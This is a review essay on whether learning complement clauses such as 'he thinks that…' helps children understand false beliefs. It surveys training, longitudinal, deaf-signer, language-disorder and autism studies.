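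Roby and Scott (2016), in *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, think that social experience, including talk, helps children do more than interpret the question. It may lead them to pay attention to people and what they can see. It also teaches them what to expect in different situations. In one story for older children, a nervous woman is walking home at night when a man approaches to ask the time, and she tells him to take her purse and not hurt her. Nobody states her false belief, so a reader has to know something about robberies to infer it. Words like "think" may also help a child retrieve a belief from memory, and conversation gives practice in setting aside one's own view when responding.

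On this account, language helps children use an ability they already have. Roby and Scott therefore expect social experience to predict performance throughout life, on nonverbal tasks as well as spoken ones. If language instead created the ability, there would be no particular reason to expect a continuing link. But Roby and Scott allow language to help at so many points that a correlation between language and false-belief scores could hardly count against their account. Their distinguishing claim is that infants represent false beliefs.

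### Two systems

Apperly and Butterfill think that infants can keep track of what others believe without understanding beliefs as such. They draw an analogy with number. A 14-month-old who has seen three objects go into a box is likely to search it three times, but one who has seen four go in tends to search only once. Some animals have comparable limits, and so do adults when they have to judge quickly or cannot count. Children overcome these limits by learning to count, which takes years, and they keep the earlier system for tracking number alongside the new one.

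For belief, the early system might track what Apperly and Butterfill call registration. A person registers an object at a location if she encountered it there and has not since encountered it anywhere else. The woman in the box experiment registers the toy in the green box, because she did not see it move. An infant who expects people to act on what they register will expect her to reach there. The infant can do this without representing the proposition "the toy is in the green box", and so without using a sentence or anything like one.

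Registration can be out of date, as a belief can be false, but it covers far less. It connects a person to an object and a place or other simple property. It couldn't capture the belief that there is *no* red ball in the cupboard, and it probably couldn't combine properties, as in a belief about a large yellow melon. It also doesn't include how an object appears to someone, such as whether she sees it from the front or the back. Apperly and Butterfill call such restrictions "signature limits". If infants, animals and adults making rapid judgements all had the same limits, that would be good evidence of a shared system.

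The flexible system has no such limits, but it is slow. Apperly and Butterfill describe a woman who reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, takes them for sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. Explaining her action means working out how her perception, belief and desire fit together, and almost any other fact about her might be relevant. They think that this system develops along with executive function, and that learning a language for describing mental states and structuring their content seems to play a critical role. Complement clauses could be part of that language. On the two-systems account, de Villiers can therefore accept the infant results and still hold that grammar makes genuine reasoning about false beliefs possible.

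The account depends on evidence of the limits it predicts. Baillargeon and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds seemed to expect a woman to mistake one toy penguin for another that looked the same. If infants can attribute a mistake about which object is which, they appear to do more than register where a given object is. Apperly and Butterfill allow that registration might extend to properties other than location, but the more it covers, the harder it is to distinguish from belief.

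### Novel movements

Two systems would be compatible with Heyes's cultural account, since only the flexible one would have to be taught. But in *False belief in infancy*, Heyes proposes a simpler explanation, that the infants are responding to new combinations of colours, shapes and movements.

Before the toy changed boxes, the infants had seen the woman reach towards the green box three times and never towards the yellow one, so a reach towards yellow was new to them and they looked at it for longer. If the woman was present when the toy moved to the yellow box, the infants had just watched something move towards yellow, which made her reach in the same direction less novel. If she was absent, the infants saw the same move, but her sudden return distracted them and disrupted their memory of it, so a reach towards yellow seemed new again.

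This explanation uses only general processes of attention and memory, and distraction is known to disrupt infants' memory in other tasks. But it works only if the woman's return disrupts their memory at just the right moment. Scott and Baillargeon reject it, and in *How fresh a look?* they object to the claim that low-level processes can account for all the infant findings. Heyes recommends control experiments with inanimate objects in place of people. If infants looked in the same pattern when there was nobody to hold a belief, novelty would be the better explanation.

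### What the accounts predict

The accounts disagree on three testable points. The table uses the developmental reading of the complement-syntax hypothesis. Not all supporters of the other accounts have addressed every question, so some entries are inferences from the role each account gives to language.

| Account | Does complement training help when the test contains no complement clause? | Do children with delayed language fail low-verbal tasks? | Does belief tracking occur without complement syntax? |
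|---|---|---|---|
| Complement syntax | Yes | Yes, until they master complement clauses | No |
| General language | Yes, but other language training should help too | Yes, in line with their overall language ability | Yes, if the person's other language is good enough |
| Conversation | Yes, if the training brings out differing perspectives | Yes, if they have missed such conversations | Yes, though comparing perspectives takes experience of conversation |
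| Executive function | Only if it also gives practice in holding back the obvious answer | Only if their executive function is weak as well | Yes, if the task demands little control |
| Early competence | Possibly, by making beliefs easier to notice or the question easier to interpret | Possibly, through lack of practice, although they can represent false beliefs | Yes, from infancy |
| Two systems | Yes, if it helps to build the flexible system | Yes, if the task requires the flexible system | Yes, within signature limits |
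| Cultural learning | Yes, if it teaches children about beliefs | Yes, if they have heard little talk about minds | Yes, if people have learned about beliefs in other ways; infants' looking may have a simpler cause |

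## Whether learning complement clauses improves children's false-belief reasoning

Children who are good at language tend to do well on false-belief tasks, but the strength of the correlation depends on the language test. De Villiers and de Villiers report that in a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan, Astington and Dack, receptive vocabulary (the words a child understands) accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief scores, semantics for 23%, general language for 27% and syntax for 29%. The memory-for-complements test accounted for 44%, which is a correlation of about 0.66, compared with about 0.35 for receptive vocabulary.

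These figures seem to favour complement syntax over language in general. But fewer studies used the memory-for-complements test than the other measures, and the later meta-analysis of 18 studies slightly favoured general language. Other embedded clauses may also predict false-belief scores. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* cites a study by Smith, Apperly and White in which three- and four-year-olds' grasp of relative clauses correlated with their success on false-belief tasks. De Villiers's hypothesis does not predict this correlation, since a relative clause cannot be false within a true sentence. Smith and colleagues concluded that the relevant skill might be embedding in general.

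*Children's Sentential Complement Use Leads the Theory of Mind Development Period* examines transcripts of everyday conversations with children from CHILDES, a public archive. Children's use of complement clauses rises just before the age at which theory of mind typically develops, and levels off soon afterwards. De Villiers would predict that order. But parents' speech to their children follows a similar pattern, so the children may be responding to a change in how adults talk to them, or the adults may be adjusting to what the children understand. Many other abilities also grow in the months before a child's fourth birthday.

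### A language test that asks about beliefs

The strongest of these correlations comes from a test that may partly measure false-belief reasoning. In one item from de Villiers and Pyers' original version, a woman thought she had bought a toy bird, but it was really a funny hat. The experimenter asked, "What did she think she bought?" A child who answers "a toy bird" has reported a false belief, so a child who doesn't know that beliefs can be false might fail the item no matter how good her grammar is.

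The overlap also runs the other way. Boeg Thomsen, Theakston and colleagues (2021), in *Do complement clauses really support false-belief reasoning?*, point out that the false-belief tasks in the same study included the question "What did you think was in the box?" It has almost the same words and structure as the question about the hat. A child who cannot parse one will have trouble with the other, and the two scores will correlate even if grammar does nothing for the child's understanding of minds. (Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis gives some reassurance here, since children did no better when the question about Maxi contained no embedded clause.)

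Using only "say" avoids an explicit question about a belief, but other difficulties remain. In the item about the bug in the girl's hair, the child sees a close-up of the leaf and never a picture of the bug. The sentence correcting the mistake also comes between the woman's claim and the question, so the child has to remember the claim while hearing something that contradicts it. Failure may therefore reflect weak memory or inhibition. Children produce sentences like "He said he has something to play with" before they are three, but questions such as "What did the girl say she was cutting?" are rare in speech and mostly appear at around four. A test built on such questions may make children seem to acquire complement clauses later than they do, and so closer to the age when they succeed at false-belief tasks.

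Boeg Thomsen, Theakston and colleagues designed a replacement with 16 items. In eight, the child repeats a sentence, such as "Jill said that she was very thirsty". In the other eight, the child answers a question about what someone said, saw, heard or hoped. Four of these comprehension items have a second sentence that conflicts with the complement clause, as when Nick finds a rope but shouts that he found a snake. The other four have no conflict. For example, Pam saw that her dad picked flowers, and then she found a vase for them. There are no pictures of the wrong answer. Children can earn partial credit, and the maximum score is 32 points.

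In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues gave the test to 76 three-year-olds. Scores on the items without a conflict correlated with false-belief scores at 0.31, and scores on the conflicting items at 0.26. If the link with false belief came only from the need to report something untrue, it should have disappeared on the items without a conflict, so it is not merely an artefact of a circular test. But the result is awkward for de Villiers too. On her account, the important achievement is accepting that the clause after "say" or "think" can be false, yet children's grasp of true clauses was just as good a predictor.

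### The same children, months later

If complement clauses help children understand false beliefs, children's mastery of complements should predict their later false-belief scores. De Villiers and Pyers (2002) tested 28 preschool children four times over a year. Complement scores at an average age of about three years and eight months predicted false-belief scores four months later, but earlier false-belief scores did not predict later complement scores. The researchers had expected the reverse, that children would need to understand false beliefs in order to understand complements. They also scored the range and complexity of the grammar in the children's recorded speech. This general measure was less closely related to false-belief success, which suggests that complement scores were not predictive merely because they reflected good grammar overall.

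This influential finding is less secure than it sounds. *Relationship between different types of complement syntax and false belief* notes that the analysis did not control for age or working memory. The one-way pattern also comes only from the interval between the second and third rounds of testing. For the previous interval, when the children were younger, de Villiers and Pyers analysed a single change-of-location task, and the influence seemed to run in both directions.

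Boeg Thomsen, Theakston and colleagues (2021) studied this earlier period more closely. They tested 48 English-speaking children aged two years nine months to three years five months, and retested 45 of them six months later. Each time, the children answered five false-belief questions, none of which contained a complement clause. The experimenter asked, "What did you first think about this box?" instead of "What did you think was in the box?", and offered raisins or a ball as answers. The researchers also measured vocabulary, general grammar, short-term and working memory, inhibition and the ability to switch between rules.

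Complement scores at the first visit predicted false-belief scores at the second, even after controlling for earlier false-belief scores. Children who scored ten points higher on the 32-point language test had roughly 1.6 times the odds of answering correctly six months later. The children also played a game in which a boy puppet said that the pig "thinks" a sticker is in one box and the cow "knows" it is in another. Those who chose the box that went with "knows" did better on false belief later. Knowing the grammar and understanding the verbs therefore seemed to contribute separately. None of the measures of memory or executive function predicted later false-belief scores, so the result is unlikely to arise because both tests require these abilities.

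But early false-belief scores also predicted later complement scores, after controlling for the children's initial complement scores. This makes sense if children who have noticed that people can be wrong find it easier to work out what "he thinks that" is for. It fits poorly with the idea that children must learn the grammar before they can reason about false beliefs. De Villiers could reply that such young children were mostly guessing or answering according to what was actually true. They averaged two correct answers out of five at the first visit and 2.6 at the second, which is no better than chance. Still, scores from pure guessing should not have predicted later complement scores.

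The study was so small that, in the researchers' own simulations, one of its size would detect predictors of false belief as strong as these only 53–62% of the time. De Villiers and de Villiers followed a much larger group, 258 children from preschools serving poor communities in Texas and Florida. The children were four and a half on average at the first test and just over five at the last. They answered 14 false-belief questions each time. Six of these needed little language because the child only had to choose a picture for a character's thought bubble. In one, a boy's fishing rod is bending, and the child lifts a flap to find a boot on the hook. The correct picture for the boy's thought is a fish.

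The average false-belief score rose from 5.9 to 9.0 out of 14. De Villiers and de Villiers analysed the results with a structural equation model, which estimates several possible paths of influence at once, and standardised the estimates so they could be compared. Early complement scores had no direct effect on later false-belief scores, but they predicted later complement scores (0.48), which were associated with false-belief scores at the same time (0.27). Early vocabulary (0.18) and early inhibitory control (0.11) had direct effects on later false-belief scores. Later vocabulary had no additional effect. De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that vocabulary and inhibition help children to get started, and that complements matter most by the end.

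That is a reasonable reading of the model, but the most important path connects two tests taken in the same round, so its coefficient cannot show which ability led to the other. Multiplying the coefficients of the two steps gives early complements an indirect effect of about 0.13 on later false belief, which is smaller than the direct effect of early vocabulary. By the last test, the children had nearly perfect scores on complements, averaging 7.3 out of 8, but still missed about five of the 14 false-belief questions. Mastering complements, at least as this test measures it, was clearly not enough for them to answer false-belief questions reliably.

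The model also bears on whether the complement test actually measures inhibition. In the best-fitting version, complement scores influenced inhibitory control, not the reverse. An earlier study by Farrant and colleagues, which tested 91 Australian children twice over a year, found that complement scores also predicted cognitive flexibility, another executive function. However, the inhibition scores in the larger study came from a single game in which children obeyed a bird and ignored a dragon. A second inhibition game barely correlated with it, so neither can be a very good measure of inhibition in general.

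Both studies also give some support to the conversation account. Farrant and colleagues found that children whose mothers talked more about mental states understood false beliefs better, and that the children's command of complements explained the whole effect, as would be expected if rich conversation helped by teaching children the grammar. In the American study, researchers had randomly assigned some of the preschools to a new curriculum with more books and activities, including work on emotions. The curriculum was not designed to teach complement clauses or theory of mind, but children in those preschools scored 9.3 out of 14 on false belief at the end of the year, compared with 7.6 in the other preschools.

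### Five training studies

A longitudinal study can't measure everything, so it may miss a factor that improves both grammar and false-belief reasoning. Experimenters can address this problem by teaching complement clauses to some children and something else to others. Five teams had done so with typically developing children before Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues ran their trial, and all five reported some benefit. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues reviewed these studies and found serious problems in each.

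Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) trained English-speaking children aged three and four. One group practised sentences about what someone had said, another practised false-belief tasks, and a third practised relative clauses. The first two groups improved on false belief and the third did not. Relative clauses are also embedded, so the comparison seems to show that embedding alone is not enough, contrary to what Smith and colleagues suspected. But most of the sentences in the complement group were direct quotations, such as "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" Boeg Thomsen and colleagues counted only two genuine complement clauses in what the children heard. These children may have learned from hearing about people who say untrue things, without learning much about grammar.

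Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and conversation. They gave German-speaking children three training sessions. One group talked with the experimenter about what a deceptive object looked like and what it really was, without using any mental-state words. Another group heard complement clauses but saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved, but children who saw deceptive objects with hardly any talk did not, so the surprise of discovering their own mistake was not enough. Children who got both the discussion and the complement clauses improved most, and Lohmann and Tomasello concluded that each kind of experience contributes separately.

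On the face of it, this is good evidence for both de Villiers and the conversation theorists. But the group that was meant to hear conversation without complements apparently heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times, which Boeg Thomsen and colleagues count as a complement construction. It contains no false proposition, so it is a poor way to teach the feature de Villiers cares about. Still, we can't say the group improved without hearing any complements.

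Alice Ann Howard Gola (2012) asked whether it matters whose thoughts a child hears about. English-speaking three- and four-year-olds improved if the complement sentences were about "you" or another person, but not if they were about "I". The study had only 12 children in each group and three false-belief questions. The sentences also differed in more than the pronoun. "Do I think this is a golf ball?" is a much odder question than "Do you think this is a golf ball?", and the "I" group heard only one subject, while the others heard several. The final test also used questions like "What does Aunt Sally think is inside this box?", which had the same form as the sentences the successful groups had practised.

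Mo and colleagues (2014) trained Mandarin-speaking children aged from three years four months to four years seven months. Children who practised complements with communication verbs later did better on false-belief tasks than those whose training involved little language. Practice with mental verbs had no such effect. This fits de Villiers's view that children learn from "say" before they learn from "think", but the communication verbs in the study were also more common than the mental verbs, which could have made them easier to learn from. One comparison group, which worked with pictures that misrepresented reality, also seems to have heard between 10 and 18 complement clauses.

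Valerie San Juan and Janet Astington reported the least encouraging results. They showed videos in two short sessions to English-speaking children between two and a half and four and a half. Children who heard complement clauses did not improve at answering false-belief questions, but their eye movements suggested that they had become better at anticipating where a character would look. One explanation is that two sessions were too few to change what children could say. Another, less favorable to the hypothesis, is that training helped only when the test used the trained grammar. The eye-tracking task used prompts such as "I wonder where she will look first for the cake", while the spoken questions contained no complement clauses.

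The central problem with all five studies is that their false-belief tests included complement clauses, which children understand better after practising them. A child who improved may have already known that people can be wrong and only now be able to follow the question. The studies also didn't measure executive function, although other research had found that three-year-olds with better executive function learn more from false-belief training. Random assignment should even out such differences on average, but it is unreliable with groups of only a dozen children.

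### Three ways to talk about a piece of soap

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues designed their trial to remove these problems. They recruited 76 three-year-olds from nurseries in Lancaster and Manchester and randomly assigned them to three groups of 25 or 26, restricting the randomisation for a few late recruits to keep the groups comparable. Each child had eight sessions of 15 to 25 minutes over about four weeks, including the tests before and after training.

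All the children did the same nine activities. In one, they saw a banana-shaped bar of soap and found out what it was, and then a finger puppet made the same discovery. In another, they looked through holes in the pages of a book and guessed which animal was coming next. In a third, a doll called Matthew searched a doll's house for his socks and other things. Half of the guesses were right, so a child could not succeed by learning that people are always mistaken.

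The groups differed only in the experimenter's key sentences. The simple-clause group heard the puppet's or doll's view as a plain statement, such as "That's a rabbit", followed by a correction if it was wrong. The second group heard first-person complements, such as "I think that that's a nice banana" and later "I thought that it was a banana!" The third group heard third-person complements, such as "He thinks that the socks are under the coffee table". The complement verbs included "think", "know", "believe", "say", "see" and "notice".

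Before and after training, every child answered five false-belief questions about a moved object, a box with unexpected contents and an object that was not what it seemed. None of these questions contained a complement clause, a precaution already used in training studies of autistic and language-disordered children, such as *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing*.

Most of the earlier evidence suggested that "he thinks" would help more than "I think", which adults often use without meaning to report a thought. Brandt, Buttelmann and colleagues (2016), in *Children’s understanding of first- and third-person perspectives in complement clauses*, tested 64 children on the difference between "think" and "know", using "I" with half of them and "the cow" or "the pig" with the others. Among the four-year-olds, understanding of the third-person sentences was more closely related to understanding their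 own false beliefs. However, each condition had only 16 children of each age.

The trial had the opposite result. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues scored the change on each false-belief question as 1 if a child went from wrong to right, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change. They estimated how much each factor contributed, using the 64 children with complete data. The main estimates are below.

| Factor | Effect on change per question | p-value |
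|---|---|---|
| First-person complements, compared with simple clauses | +0.35 | 0.02 |
| Third-person complements, compared with simple clauses | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Each point on the complement pretest, in the simple-clause group | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| How much each pretest point alters the first-person advantage | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| How much each pretest point alters the third-person advantage | −0.01 | 0.46 |
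| Each point on an inhibitory-control game | +0.06 | 0.0002 |
| Vocabulary | +0.08 | 0.004 |
| Each point on a working-memory test | −0.07 | 0.008 |

Only the first-person group did significantly better than the simple-clause group. But the first-person and third-person groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.29), so the results do not show that first-person complements are better than third-person ones. The estimated effect for the third-person group was also positive, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

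In the model, the benefit of training depends on a child's pretest score, and 0.35 is the advantage for a child who started with zero points on the complement test. Over five questions, that is a large gain of about one and three-quarter extra correct answers. But the advantage shrinks by about 0.03 with each pretest point, so it falls to roughly one extra correct answer for a child who started with five points, and to about a quarter of one for a child who started with ten, which is close to the average. These figures are approximate because the published estimates are rounded, but they agree with the modest progress of the children as a whole, whose average rose from 1.97 correct answers to 2.29.

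The trial therefore found a sizeable benefit for children whose grammar was weak and little for the rest. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, since children who already have the grammar should not need to be taught it. The trend went the other way in the simple-clause group, where children with a better grasp of complements tended to make more progress. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues suggest that these children could use grammar they already had to make sense of the activities. In the two groups that heard complements, the children whose complement scores improved most also tended to improve most on false belief (p = 0.045).

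Boeg Thomsen and colleagues offer two explanations for why first-person sentences did so well. Children hear "I think" far more often than "he thinks", so they may process it more easily and have more chances to connect the training with everyday talk. A first-person sentence also involves only one perspective besides the child's own, while "he thinks" involves both the speaker's and another person's. The puppets' use of the past tense may also matter. "I think it's a banana" can mean little more than "maybe it's a banana", but "I thought that it was a banana", said by someone who now knows it is soap, can only describe a mistake.

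In an exploratory analysis, the two kinds of sentence seemed to help at different stages. When the researchers replaced the total pretest score with a score for the easiest complement sentences, first-person training again had a significant effect, and it helped the weakest children most. When they used the score for the hardest sentences, third-person training had the significant effect. This pattern could reconcile the trial with the earlier findings, but it rests on small differences within groups of about 25 children, and the researchers had not planned the analysis to test such a prediction.

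Other factors also predicted improvement. Across all three groups, including the one that heard no complements, children with better inhibitory control improved more. This suggests that such children learn more from activities about conflicting perspectives, however the experimenter describes them. De Villiers and de Villiers describe the result as a sign that complement training works best for children with good executive function, but the estimate is not specific to complement training. Children with *weaker* working memory also improved more, perhaps because the repetitive one-to-one sessions gave them something they could not easily get from the confusion of everyday life.

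### Why a cause may not be a requirement

The trial is the best evidence so far that complement clauses help typically developing children reason about false beliefs. The groups had the same puppets, surprises and amount of attention, so none of these can explain why, among children with weak grammar, one group gained more than another. The test questions used no complement clauses, so a better understanding of the questions can't explain the difference either. This answers the most serious objection to the five earlier studies and makes their results more credible.

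However, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they chose the final model by removing predictors one at a time, which can make the remaining effects look more reliable than they are. The two experimenters who trained the children also tested them. The test was also noisy, since some children lost two or three of their five points in three weeks, and they are unlikely to have forgotten what a false belief is. Given these problems, a p-value of 0.02 calls for a replication, preferably with more questions per child.

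Even if the effect is real, it may not come from the grammar. Children in the simple-clause group heard "That's a rabbit", while children in the first-person group heard "I think that that's a rabbit". The second sentence has an embedded clause, but it also has a mental verb and makes clear whose idea it is. A fairer test of syntax would include a group that hears mental verbs without complement clauses, as in "The cow thinks so". The 2021 longitudinal study left the same question open, because it also tested "think" and "know" only in sentences with complements. The weak result for third-person sentences adds to the doubt, since "he thinks that" has the same structure as "I think that".

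A training study cannot establish de Villiers's original claim that complement clauses are necessary for false-belief reasoning. If hearing complement clauses speeds up this reasoning, they are one cause of it, but to show that they are necessary, a study would have to show that children without them never develop it. The average child in the trial already had some command of complements and could answer some false-belief questions before the first session. Children in the simple-clause group still heard complement clauses at home and at nursery, and some of them gained as many as three points. De Villiers and de Villiers accept that training studies cannot settle whether children normally come to understand false beliefs by learning complement clauses.

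The earlier studies show that extra practice with complement clauses is not the only thing that improves children's false-belief reasoning. Children in Hale and Tager-Flusberg's study also improved after practising false-belief tasks directly, and those in Lohmann and Tomasello's improved after talking about what a deceptive object looked like and what it was. These children already knew some complement clauses, however, so the results do not prove that the grammar is unnecessary. No ethical experiment could keep a child from hearing complement clauses, so evidence about necessity has to come from people who, for other reasons, have not learned them or have lost them.

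## Deaf children, children with language disorder and autistic children

Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and few of these parents ever sign fluently, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017). Unless hearing aids or implants give them good access to speech, these children learn their first language late, including its complement clauses. De Villiers and de Villiers consider them especially relevant because they do not usually have other developmental problems. They have typical general intelligence and have had as many years as hearing children to watch people look for things in the wrong place, but they have missed out on language.

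The other 5–10% have deaf parents who sign. Researchers call these children native signers because they learn a sign language from birth, as hearing children learn a spoken one. Comparing them with deaf children who started signing late separates the effect of late language from the effect of deafness.

### Native signers and late signers

In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the Sally–Anne task to 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children, through an interpreter who signed and spoke. The children were about ten and a half on average, but only 35% passed both versions. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, note that the two children with deaf, signing parents did well. Their success led Peterson and Siegal to compare several groups on three false-belief tasks.

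| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signers (deaf, hearing families) | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Autistic children | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did no better than the autistic children and much worse than hearing children half their age. The deaf children who used speech did about as well as the native signers, but their hearing loss was less severe, so they could presumably follow more of what people said around them.

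Brenda Schick, Peter and Jill de Villiers and Robert Hoffmeister (2007) tested false-belief understanding in a much larger group, 176 deaf children aged almost four to just over eight. Some used American Sign Language and others spoken English. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed whichever language they used, while native signers kept up with hearing children. De Villiers and de Villiers report that vocabulary and comprehension of complement clauses both predicted these children's false-belief scores, even on tasks that required little language.

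Language-delayed deaf children have trouble with low-verbal tasks as well as spoken ones, so they seem to struggle with the reasoning and not only with understanding the question. However, vocabulary predicted success as well as complements did, and the general-language account can explain this as easily as de Villiers can.

Most of these children eventually pass theory-of-mind tests. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues tested deaf children aged 4 to 16 who were growing up with spoken language, and found that those aged 13 to 16 were significantly more likely to pass than the younger ones. The complement-syntax hypothesis predicts such a delay, provided the teenagers had learned the grammar by then.

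Earlier access to language seems to shorten the delay. Cochlear implants bypass damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulate the auditory nerve. Meristo and Surian review one study of 13 children who had received implants between the ages of two and five. At age eight, only 8% passed every false-belief task, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers. A more recent study tested 25 children who had received implants at about 12 months and whose language was as good as that of hearing children their age. On the moved-object task, 60% passed, compared with 68% of the hearing children. The second study included no control questions, so both figures may be too high, but the similarity between the groups suggests that deafness itself does not cause the delay.

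### Signers in Nicaragua

Studies of children cannot easily show what happens to someone who goes without a full language for decades. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, deaf children in Nicaragua came together at an expanded centre for special education in Managua. They had no sign language in common and nobody to learn one from, so they began to create their own. Children who arrived later learned the language from this first cohort and developed it further.

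Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. They counted the participants' signs for mental states and gave them a low-verbal false-belief task. In the picture story that Scientific American describes, two boys store a toy under a bed, and one moves it after the other has left. Adults who had learned an early form of their sign language as children used few signs for mental states and did not show that they understood false beliefs. Those whose language developed over the two years made matching progress on the false-belief task.

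A lifetime among other people had not been enough to give these adults the ability, as Heyes's cultural account predicts. The result also counts against the idea that the ability appears with age regardless of language. But Pyers and Senghas measured mental-state vocabulary, not complement clauses. A signer who learns to say "think" and "know" may also be learning to embed clauses, and is certainly having new conversations, so the improvement could come from the vocabulary, the syntax or the conversations.

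Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl tested 22 Nicaraguans, some of whom had begun learning Nicaraguan Sign Language before age ten and the others after twelve. The test was to choose the picture that belonged in a character's thought bubble. According to Meristo and Surian, ten of the 11 early learners passed, but only four of the 11 late learners did. Both groups also retold a silent cartoon, and their signing was about equally complex. The late learners mentioned several kinds of mental state but often left out deception and ignorance. If their grammar was as good as the early learners', grammar cannot explain why more of them failed. However, there was no standard test of the language, and equally complex stories need not contain equally good complement clauses.

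Some deaf Nicaraguans never join the signing community. They communicate with their hearing families through gestures of their own, which researchers call homesign. Homesign has some regular grammar, including a way to mark the subject of a sentence, but the family never fully shares it. Gagne and Coppola compared four homesigners aged 26 to 35 with six signers from the first cohort and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little schooling.

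The homesigners did as well as both other groups on tasks about what someone sees. For example, when a card had a picture of a cat on one side and a cap on the other, they could tell which one the experimenter was looking at. They could also work out how an object looked from her side. They passed the false-photograph task, in which a photograph no longer matches the scene, so they could remember how the scene had been earlier and report this when the scene had since changed. But they did poorly on false-belief tasks with minimal language demands.

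Three-year-olds also fail the photograph task, so the homesigners' difficulty was more specific than theirs and seems to concern beliefs. The hearing adults had no more schooling than the homesigners and still outperformed them, so lack of education is unlikely to be the main reason. But there were only four homesigners, and some people in the comparison groups also failed. Homesigners also lack a conventional grammar, shared words for mental states and fluent conversation, so their results are strong evidence that language is important but can't show which part of it matters.

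### Late grammar or missed conversation

A deaf child whose parents do not sign misses both complement clauses and conversations about what people think. To separate the effects of the two, researchers need to compare children who have similar grammar but different experience of such conversations.

Teachers rated the expressive language, comprehension and vocabulary of Peterson and Siegal's three groups of deaf children from 1 to 5, and the groups' averages did not differ significantly. Yet the late signers did worse on false belief than the native signers, which suggests that current language ability is not all that matters. Late signers also lag behind native signers on picture-based tasks when researchers match the two groups on a test of sign comprehension. The gap may depend on how long a child has been able to talk with the family about things that are not in view. But the teachers'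 ratings did not measure complement clauses in particular, so the groups could still have differed in how well they had mastered them.

Meristo and colleagues gave eight theory-of-mind tasks, several harder than the standard false-belief task, to 61 deaf children at schools in Estonia and Sweden. The children's average age was about 12. Native signers at bilingual schools, which taught in sign and speech, scored 6.59 on average, almost the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught through speech and lip-reading scored only 4.46, no better than late signers. All the native signers had learned sign language at home from birth, and teachers judged all the deaf children fluent in it. Both groups of native signers should therefore have known the grammar, so the difference between them fits the conversation account better than the complement-syntax hypothesis. However, the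 comparison included only 24 native signers, and they were not randomly assigned to schools.

The most surprising evidence comes from Meristo and colleagues, who showed a silent film to ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, almost two years old on average. The deaf children had hearing parents and used implants or hearing aids. In the film, a cat chases a mouse through a Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box, the cat goes away, and the mouse moves to the other box. As the children watched the cat return and enter the tunnel, a camera recorded which exit they looked at.

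All ten hearing children looked first at the exit where the cat had last seen the mouse, and none of the ten deaf children did. When the cat had a true belief, eight children in each group looked first at the correct exit. Children can follow the film without language, so the deaf children cannot have misunderstood a question. The hearing children were at least a year too young to have mastered complement clauses, so that mastery cannot explain their success. If the result holds, something about early conversation or communication must affect belief tracking long before complex grammar does.

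De Villiers could reply that looking at the right exit is not the kind of reasoning her hypothesis covers. The result is harder to reconcile with a simple version of early competence, in which infants represent false beliefs whatever their experience, though Roby and Scott expect social experience to affect even nonverbal performance. But the groups were very small, and Meristo and Surian warn that other researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate important findings from looking tasks with hearing infants.

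Brain imaging gives some support to the view that learning language late affects more than test performance. The right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds more selectively to stories about thoughts as children grow up. Researchers scanned 12 deaf children who were fluent in American Sign Language but had first encountered it up to seven years late. Their responses in this region were more like those of younger children with a similar amount of language experience than those of native signers their own age. The scans cannot show whether this difference came from missing early grammar or early conversation.

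Research on deaf children shows that, without a language for talking about people, watching them is usually not enough for a child to learn about false beliefs at the typical age. Grammar and conversation may both matter, but this research does not show that the delay comes from lacking complement clauses, because a child who gains access to a language gets its grammar, words and conversations together.

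### Developmental language disorder

Children with developmental language disorder can hear the language spoken around them, but they have lasting difficulty learning it, and complement clauses are among the structures they find hard. If missed opportunities for conversation fully explained delayed false-belief reasoning, these children should be less affected than late-signing deaf children. They are delayed nonetheless, though less than autistic children, and *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing* cites evidence that they also struggle with tasks that have few language demands.

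*Theory of mind in SLI revisited* directly tests the connection between complement clauses and understanding false belief. Twenty children with language disorder, 34 autistic children and 30 typically developing children arranged pictures into stories, some of which made sense only if a character had a false belief. They also matched sentences with pictures. Among the children with language disorder, those who understood complement clauses better did better on the picture stories. Children from the three groups who were equally good at complements also performed similarly on false belief.

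The researchers then compared "John says that the earth is flat" with "John sees that the earth is flat". Both sentences embed a clause, but only the first can be true when that clause is false. After allowing for non-verbal reasoning, only the first kind of clause was significantly related to performance on the picture stories. Because the two sentences are equally complex, this is better evidence for de Villiers' restricted hypothesis than a correlation with grammar in general would be.

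Still, a child may struggle with "says that" because they do not grasp that people can be wrong. Good performance by children with good grammar also does not show that grammar produced it. Findings from children with language disorder do not entirely rule out the conversation account either, since a child who misunderstands complex sentences gets less out of a conversation than other children do, and may hear people disagree without being able to work out what they disagree about.

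### How autistic children might pass

Some autistic children have good grammar but fail false-belief tasks, so complement syntax is not sufficient for passing them. Between 20% and 50% of autistic children do pass, though many of these still have great difficulty with everyday social life. If autism involves an impaired theory of mind, as many psychologists have held, their success needs an explanation.

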